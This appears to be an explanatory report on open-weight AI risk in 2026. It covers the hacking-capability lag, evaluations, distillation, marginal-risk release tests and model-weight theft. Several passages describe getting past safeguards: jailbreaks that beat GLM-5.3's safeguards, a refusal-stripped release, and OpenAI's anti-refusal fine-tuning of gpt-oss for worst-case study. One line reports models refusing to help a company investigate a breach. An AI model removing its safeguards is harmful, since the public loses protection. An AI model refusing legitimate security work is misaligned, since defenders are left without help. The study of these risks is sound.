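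Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI's results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected target. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers examined the model before the planned weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, up to arbitrary code execution,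 which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven runs. An attacker may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten runs is too little data to estimate the rate well, but it shows that the average of 17 steps understates what the model can sometimes do.

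The testers switched off the hosted safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A member of the public might therefore have got more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model with its safeguards on.

The evaluation was preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

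### A jump in August

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, and that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months earlier. Both models have the same base, so all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were well ahead, at 78.0% and 76.5%.

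Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had judged too dangerous to release publicly in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous, but Z.ai's own scores also show a large jump.

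Other results are less dramatic. Barry and a colleague at the research institute Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that lag puts it at the level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 caught up more on building exploits, which Z.ai had it practise in training, than on hacking in general.

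### Lags outside hacking

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates of the lag for other abilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months. It found an average of four months for 2026 up to late May, so the general lag did not shrink while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the hacking lag narrow. AISI had earlier reported a general lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

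| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models in early 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Best open models | About 7 months |

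The lag is longer for people who can't run the largest models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the leading models within a year.

Open models have almost caught up with closed models on written science questions. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. But most leading models now score above 90% on that test, so it can't distinguish them well. The gap was wider on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. None of these figures measures how well a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work that dominates the biological risk estimates.

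CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

### Whether closed models feed their open rivals

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may be part of how open models catch up. Researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8; Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese companies were distilling leading American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

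The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out on July 16, because of the shutdown in June. That might have been enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but not for training a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Moonshot would have had much longer to collect answers from older models.

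The Decoder also suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models, even when distillation transfers general ability.

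GLM-5.3's training suggests that a developer can get those abilities without distillation. Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. Z.ai may also have used some distillation, but blocking hacking answers on closed services won't prevent open models from learning to hack through practice. Such practice is harder to arrange in biology because checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work. Measures against distillation might therefore lengthen the lag more in biology than in hacking.

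### A moving frontier and a fixed threshold

A six-month lag keeps open models safely behind indefinitely only if the danger comes from having the best model, rather than one that is good enough. The events of 2026 show the difference, if "good enough" means able to build complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations only |
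| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which reaches full code execution on none of the 41 flaws |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| End of August | Z.ai publishes the weights, and a start-up launches a version stripped of its refusals |

The delay was between four and five months. In September, open models were still well behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that gap no longer protected at all against someone who needed only the abilities of Mythos Preview.

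In the earlier formula, w was 0 for roughly the first four and a half months and 1 afterwards. If a tenth of misuse gets past the safeguards on closed models, closed weights prevented about a third of the added risk in the first year after April, and they prevent none in later years. The claim that closed safeguards only postpone misuse is therefore right for a fixed threshold, as long as someone keeps publishing comparable weights.

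That condition may not always hold. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro in an attempt to publish a strong general model with weaker hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. If open developers adopted lasting restrictions too, the delay for the most dangerous abilities could be much longer than the general lag.

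A permanent lead is also more useful against some threats than others. In hacking, defenders with newer models can keep finding flaws that attackers with older models would miss. In biology, a known virus doesn't become harder to make when a better model comes out, so if a novice's model is good enough, it matters little how far behind it is.

### What defenders do with the time

Postponing an attack can prevent deaths even if nobody uses the extra time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 for using the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones to build defences. AISI makes the same point about hacking, and describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

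Anthropic planned Project Glasswing around this idea. Trusted defenders in the programme used Mythos Preview to search critical software for weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 had a similar purpose but gave defenders much less time.

Finding a flaw protects users only once somebody writes a fix and they install it. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, and Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay. For six recent Firefox releases, the model worked out the underlying flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Programmes like Glasswing could therefore help attackers if they produce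 fixes faster than users receive them. Getting fixes to users sooner might now be worth more than finding many more flaws.

Some organisations also can't respond quickly. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Governments can be slow too. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, but Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

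Open weights also help defenders. When American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a breach, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A longer delay would keep such tools from some defenders who don't qualify for programmes like Glasswing, so part of the delay's benefit depends on who gets early access.

By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but investigators may take months to trace an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

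### Why biology needs an earlier start

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Biological defences take much longer, because vaccines need trials and factories, and mandatory screening of DNA orders needs new rules and people to enforce them. A six-month lag may be long enough to fix many software flaws but far too short to put these biological defences in place.

An invented example using Righetti's figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that on January 1, 2027, closed models reach the level in Righetti's main AI scenario, where unrestricted help would add 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. Governments start work that day on mandatory DNA screening, which takes two years to introduce and then halves attackers' chance of success. As before, a tenth of misuse gets past the safeguards on closed models.

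| Lag | Open models reach the same level | Added risk over 2027 and 2028 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 1, 2027 | 1.70 |
| 6 months | July 1, 2027 | 1.32 |
| 12 months | January 1, 2028 | 0.94 |
| 24 months | January 1, 2029 | 0.17 |

A six-month lag prevents less than a quarter of the added risk, because open models reach the dangerous level 18 months before screening starts. Each extra month of lag reduces the added risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly 900 expected deaths on Righetti's figures.

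If governments had started two years earlier, screening would already be in place when closed models reached the dangerous level. With a six-month lag, the added risk would then be 0.66 points instead of 1.32. Achieving the same reduction by delay alone would take a lag of about 16 months, more than twice the six to seven months Barry measured for hacking.

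## Judging a release by the risk it adds

A developer about to publish a model can ask how much risk its own release would add, though it can't introduce DNA screening and has only limited influence over how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the earlier formula, with q at 0.1, the first comparable weights to become public add about 0.77 percentage points of risk a year, and the second set adds nothing because w is already 1. A test based on marginal risk would therefore treat two equally dangerous models very differently, depending on which came out first.

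### The steps of the test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test from computer security. The test has six steps, which the table fills in with Righetti's figures for bioterrorism.

| Step | What the assessor works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | One to five people, acting for no state, make a known virus |
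| Existing risk | How likely the harm is already | 0.15% a year |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way | Patchy, mostly voluntary DNA screening |
| Evidence of added risk | What the model makes possible beyond that | 0.85 points, if everyone gets unrestricted help |
| Ease of defending | Whether defences can adapt | Mandatory screening would help, but takes time to introduce |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | The added risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 points |

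Most of the problems are in the fourth step. Righetti's figure of 0.85 points is relative to AI of about 2023 quality, so a comparison with today's open models would give a smaller figure.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those studies could still be right, but if an open model gives someone facts about a virus that are also on Wikipedia, its answer alone is not evidence of added risk.

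They also applied the test. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images made without consent, but low for automated tools that find software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 now builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, so those assumptions need checking again.

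Kapoor and colleagues don't present the test as a complete rule for deciding what to publish. It doesn't weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, and it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### From the test to government policy

The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea of marginal risk in a 2024 report to the president. It counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, from small models or other technology such as search engines, and from weights already published. The agency recommended that the government monitor open models for signs of danger instead of restricting them. It also cautioned that publishing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

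The agency acknowledged a weakness in monitoring. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may emerge only after the developer has published them.

Few restrictions have followed. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025, and six months later *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes government involvement as mostly about transparency. California, for example, requires leading developers to disclose how they manage risk. Zhang writes that official bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Both models that the US government ordered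 Anthropic to restrict in June 2026 were closed.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer can gather some of the evidence before release by attacking its own model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

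The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 challenges like those used in security competitions. They compared its results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

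| Test | Harmfully trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
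| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

OpenAI's summary is that the model stayed below o3. Its own tests support this, with one small exception, but in SecureBio's tests the two models scored about the same. The comparison matters because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another closed product, as High in biology, so the margin below the threshold may not have been large.

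An open model scoring below o3 is also weak evidence about marginal risk. In biology, the researchers used a non-refusing version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. The public version of o3 had hosted safeguards, so a slightly weaker open model could still add risk.

The comparison with open rivals is more useful for judging added risk. The harmfully trained gpt-oss generally outscored them in biology, though often only slightly. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rivals the same harmful training, so some of its lead came from that training. On most tests, at least one open rival scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

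In hacking, the extra training barely helped. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone on a live network probably couldn't without being noticed.

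A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some results also had error margins of several percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the study. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Its internal safety group then concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

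The model card also shows that the baseline can change during an evaluation. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI cited their scores as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Those two releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, though the model itself was no less dangerous.

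### When outsiders test the model afterwards

Many open models reach the public before any outside body has reported on them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI evaluated it later that month and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. An evaluation after release can warn defenders and improve the baseline for the next model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to publish.

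In January 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K2.5 on its Kimi website as "the most powerful open-source model to date". If that lead extended to dangerous abilities, Moonshot could not have argued that an equally capable open model was already available. The developer with the best open model therefore has the most reason to test before publishing. In July, UK AISI and CAISI did at least examine Kimi K3's hacking ability before the planned release of its weights.

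### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on marginal risk alone. A series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even though no single release added much risk.

Suppose a developer may publish any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best existing open one. Ten releases in a row could then raise capability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ − 1), and fifteen could more than double it, even though each release passes the test. When error margins are several points wide, a 5% improvement can look like no improvement, so ten developers could each honestly report that their model was about as capable as the last.

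Progress has sometimes come in much bigger steps. GLM-5.3 scored 70% higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 had a month earlier, although different organisations ran the two evaluations. A marginal test should detect a jump that large, but it could miss the same rise spread over eleven releases.

A 63% higher score also needn't mean 63% more risk. The risk might hardly change for nine releases and then rise sharply when the tenth model can help with the hardest step of an attack.

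### Ways to stop the climb

One remedy is an absolute threshold, which compares each model with a fixed level of danger instead of with the latest open model. OpenAI used its High threshold this way, alongside the comparison with rival open models. But the company defines High partly by how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do otherwise. If "otherwise" includes using every open model published so far, the threshold rises as open models improve. To keep the threshold fixed, OpenAI would need to measure that help against what novices could do as of a specific date.

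Assessors could instead compare every new model with what was available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, and cap the total increase in risk. If the cap were 20% and each release raised risk by 5%, the fourth release would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that the model raised risk by no more than each of the previous three, and someone would need the authority to refuse the release anyway.

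Others doubt that withholding a model achieves anything. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Withholding does achieve very little if comparable weights are already public, but if a rival is a month away from publishing, it still delays public access by a month. In the earlier example, each month of delay prevented about 0.06 points of added risk.

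The argument can also become self-fulfilling. Five developers could each publish because they expect the other four to, even if all five would prefer that nobody did. A shared threshold could change those expectations, but five separate marginal-risk tests would not.

### Why open models have no agreed threshold

No such shared threshold exists. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in November, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, which publishes open models and so has a stake in how strict any threshold is.

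Developers of open models can't simply reuse the thresholds for closed models, because those thresholds are based on having hosted safeguards. An open model needs a wider margin of safety, so its threshold should be set at a lower level of capability. The developer should also assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. Nobody can yet reliably predict how well safeguards will survive such tampering.

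The right level also depends on how well society can cope. On this view, a model might be acceptable where DNA companies screen every order and unacceptable where they don't. That makes sense for a service that operates in one country, but anyone in the world can download published weights, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared countries.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for no release. They leave the boundaries largely to overall judgement. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Without an absolute limit, a company that always stayed a year behind the frontier could keep qualifying for lighter checks while its models became steadily more dangerous. They partly guard against this by advising developers to review periodically whether small increases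 in risk have added up.

Testing methods are another obstacle. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's skill, money and time before testing. Otherwise two developers can use the same threshold and mean different things by it. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a seven-figure computing budget, while the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had less than $30,000.

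### One release and the whole field

A marginal test can show whether a particular release should change an estimate of total risk. The gpt-oss study suggests that this release should have changed the estimate of biological risk very little. The study doesn't show how much risk earlier open models had already added, which OpenAI did not set out to measure.

Adding up the marginal risks of many releases doesn't give that total either. Suppose ten developers plan to publish equally dangerous weights, one developer each month, and no comparable weights are public yet. If only the first developer held back, the second would publish a month later, so the first release adds about 0.06 points. Each of the other nine adds nothing, because comparable weights are already public. The ten marginal risks add up to about 0.06 points, but holding back all ten releases would prevent about 0.77 points in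 the first year alone.

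## Weight theft: who could do it and what would follow

A developer that decides not to publish a model still keeps the weights on its own machines, where someone may try to steal them. A theft could undo the decision completely or make little difference, depending on who takes the weights and what they do with them.

### Attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how someone might steal a leading model and what it would take to stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. They listed 38 kinds of attack, most of which attackers had already used against real organisations.

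Many ways of stealing model weights are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as breaking in through outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others exploit a supplier or a less carefully stored copy of the weights. Attackers can also bribe or blackmail staff, or get one of their own people hired. The most extreme methods are armed break-ins and military takeovers. A company can defend itself well against one kind of attack and remain exposed to the rest.

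RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. A company at a given level should be able to protect its weights from theft by the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
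| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The experts also rated how likely each class was to succeed at each kind of attack. They judged eight kinds to be probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, and RAND warns that the ratings may understate what states can do. State intrusions often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of state attacks they know of never become public. States can also cheaply reuse hacking tools they have already built.

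The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company that limits how fast data can leave its network has more time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, copying out two terabytes would take more than two days. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's own assessment, reports that Anthropic uses such limits and requires two people to approve access to the weights. The company's assessment lists ten controls but redacts caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

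### How well the leading companies are protected

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported the security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither is fully at SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since an outside reviewer could miss both defences and weaknesses.

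EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the security rating applies to the companies, not to individual models, so it doesn't show whether either company guards its most dangerous model more closely than the rest. This is only a weak objection to the main finding that the companies are highly vulnerable to state hackers, because Anthropic had already conceded it. In August the company wrote that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer meets that standard.

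For mass misuse, whether a company reaches SL3 or falls just short could matter more than whether it can stop China. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while a criminal might sell it and an angry employee or an activist might post it online. SL3 is meant to stop these non-government attackers, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, which leaves a gap in its protections against the people most likely to spread a copy.

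To improve security, Rosen told the *Financial Times*, companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that adopts them alone therefore risks falling behind its competitors. This supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that governments should require AI companies to do more.

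Some weaknesses are also hard to fix later. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that thieves could steal models from today's top data centres, and probably from the most advanced ones under construction. Edouard Harris, one of the people behind the warning, fears that dozens of sites could prove impossible to upgrade to the necessary security.

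AI may also let weaker attackers do what only stronger ones could do in 2024, when RAND published its ratings. In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in is evidence that a small team can now get further than its size would suggest, but it doesn't show that three people could steal a leading model, because getting into a company's systems is only one step towards its weights.

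Anthropic expects weight theft to become a more attractive way to get unrestricted use of a model as developers verify customers more carefully and make distillation harder. A developer that lowers q, the share of misuse that gets past its safeguards in the earlier formula, may therefore raise the chance of theft. It would need to improve its safeguards and its weight security together.

### What has leaked so far

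The two best-known leaks did not require a break-in. Meta had given the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online. In January 2024, a model known as Miqu began to circulate. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

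As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to such theft, but did not report that it had happened.

This clean record is good evidence that no thief has published such a model, because people would have noticed, but it is much weaker evidence that no state has a secret copy. The Washington Times (2024) relays a story from Harris about a security official at a leading AI company who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. Harris and his colleagues at the consultancy Gladstone AI were puzzled that anyone expected spies to reveal what they had stolen. The newspaper got the story third-hand, but the reasoning would be mistaken whoever used it.

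Unauthorised use of a service often appears in the same news stories as weight theft. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks, but they never had the weights. Filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests were off at the time, as they had been for all such contractors for eleven months without Anthropic noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off the unauthorised access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

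CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling its models since February 2026. RAND includes distillation among its 38 kinds of attack, but distillation produces an imitation that may lack some of the original model's ability, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original. Counting these accusations as weight thefts would make it seem that attackers had already defeated the protections that RAND's levels measure.

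### Where a stolen copy might go

In the informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee discusses why someone might want a copy. The motive largely determines how far the copy spreads. The table gives rough judgements about five possible outcomes.

| What the thief does | Who gains access | Would defenders know? | Harm compared with open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for research | One government | Probably not for years | Much less misuse by individuals, but possibly a large strategic gain |
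| Uses it in its own operations | One government or criminal group | They might notice attacks without learning which model helped | Far fewer attackers, but much more capable ones |
| Sells it | A few governments or rich groups | Perhaps, through intelligence on the buyers | Still fewer attackers, with a growing chance of a leak |
| Lets it leak | Anyone the holders' contacts pass it to | Probably, once many people have it | Close to open release if the copy keeps spreading |
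| Publishes it | Anyone who can run it | Probably within days | At least as much, because nobody prepared the model for release |

A government that keeps a stolen copy for research might hope to learn how its rival builds models. Banerjee thinks it would learn less than one might expect, because weights reveal a model's structure but little about how the developer trained it. But an attacker able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's training secrets. The government could also use the model to speed up its own AI research, which Banerjee considers one of the better reasons to steal a model that isn't yet on the market.

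A government could instead use the copy against other countries. Faisal notes, for example, that a thief who obtained the encryption weaknesses AI companies have recently found could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. According to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Decrypting it would be a disaster for the countries affected, but not catastrophic misuse in the sense of mass death, whereas using a stolen model in a biological weapons programme could be. Such a programme already has trained virologists and laboratories, so it would depend on the AI less than a novice would, but it would have a far better chance of carrying out its plan.

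Defenders would have trouble linking either kind of operation to the theft, because investigators would see only the results, which skilled human hackers might also have produced.

Selling the weights would increase the number of holders. Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but doubts that it is worth much when open models are only a few months behind. A lone attacker could not afford a copy at anything like that price. The larger danger is that every buyer has its own employees, contractors and security problems. If each holder independently had a 5% chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of ten holders would leak them in a year would be about 40%. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who had permission to hold a copy, so this is a realistic way for secretly stolen weights to become public.

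Deliberate publication seems less likely from a state than from anybody else. A government that published a stolen American model would reveal the theft, which could badly damage its diplomatic relations. The developer could also prove that the model was its own. Banerjee describes training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer can later try on a suspected copy. Activists who believe all models should be open might accept the consequences, but Banerjee doubts they have the skill to steal a leading model unless AI gives attackers a very large advantage over defenders. An insider who shared their views would need much less skill.

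In the earlier example, stolen weights added about a hundred times as much risk from lone attackers when everyone could get a copy as when only 1% of those attackers could. For that kind of attack, a developer might therefore reduce expected deaths more by spending money on stopping insiders and criminals than by spending the same amount on stopping intelligence services. The opposite could be true for war or state weapons programmes, which the example doesn't cover.

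### When theft decides the total

If stolen weights spread to everyone, people only get capabilities sooner than they would have from open-weight models. The effect on lone attackers therefore depends on how long they would otherwise have had to wait.

The next table compares the risk that a stolen copy adds with the risk that later open models add over the two years after a theft. It uses Righetti's figure of 0.85 percentage points a year for the risk that unrestricted AI help would add, and again assumes that a tenth of misuse gets past the safeguards on closed models. The figures for the lags and the spread of the copy are invented.

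| Case | Added by the stolen copy (points over two years) | Added by later open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model on sale, open weights 4 months behind, copy spreads to everyone | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| The same, but the copy reaches only 1% of would-be attackers | 0.003 | 1.28 |
| Model on sale, open weights 24 months behind, copy spreads to everyone | 1.53 | 0 |
| Model unreleased for 6 months, open weights 4 months behind after that, copy spreads to everyone | 0.68 | 0.89 |

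If comparable open models follow a closed model within four months, open release accounts for most of the risk even after the worst kind of theft, but if they take two years, the theft accounts for all of it. If open developers stopped publishing dangerous models, or filtered them successfully, the stolen copy would keep adding risk until a comparable open model appeared. Restrictions on open release therefore make weight security more important, because the release of comparable open models is the main reason a theft would soon stop mattering.

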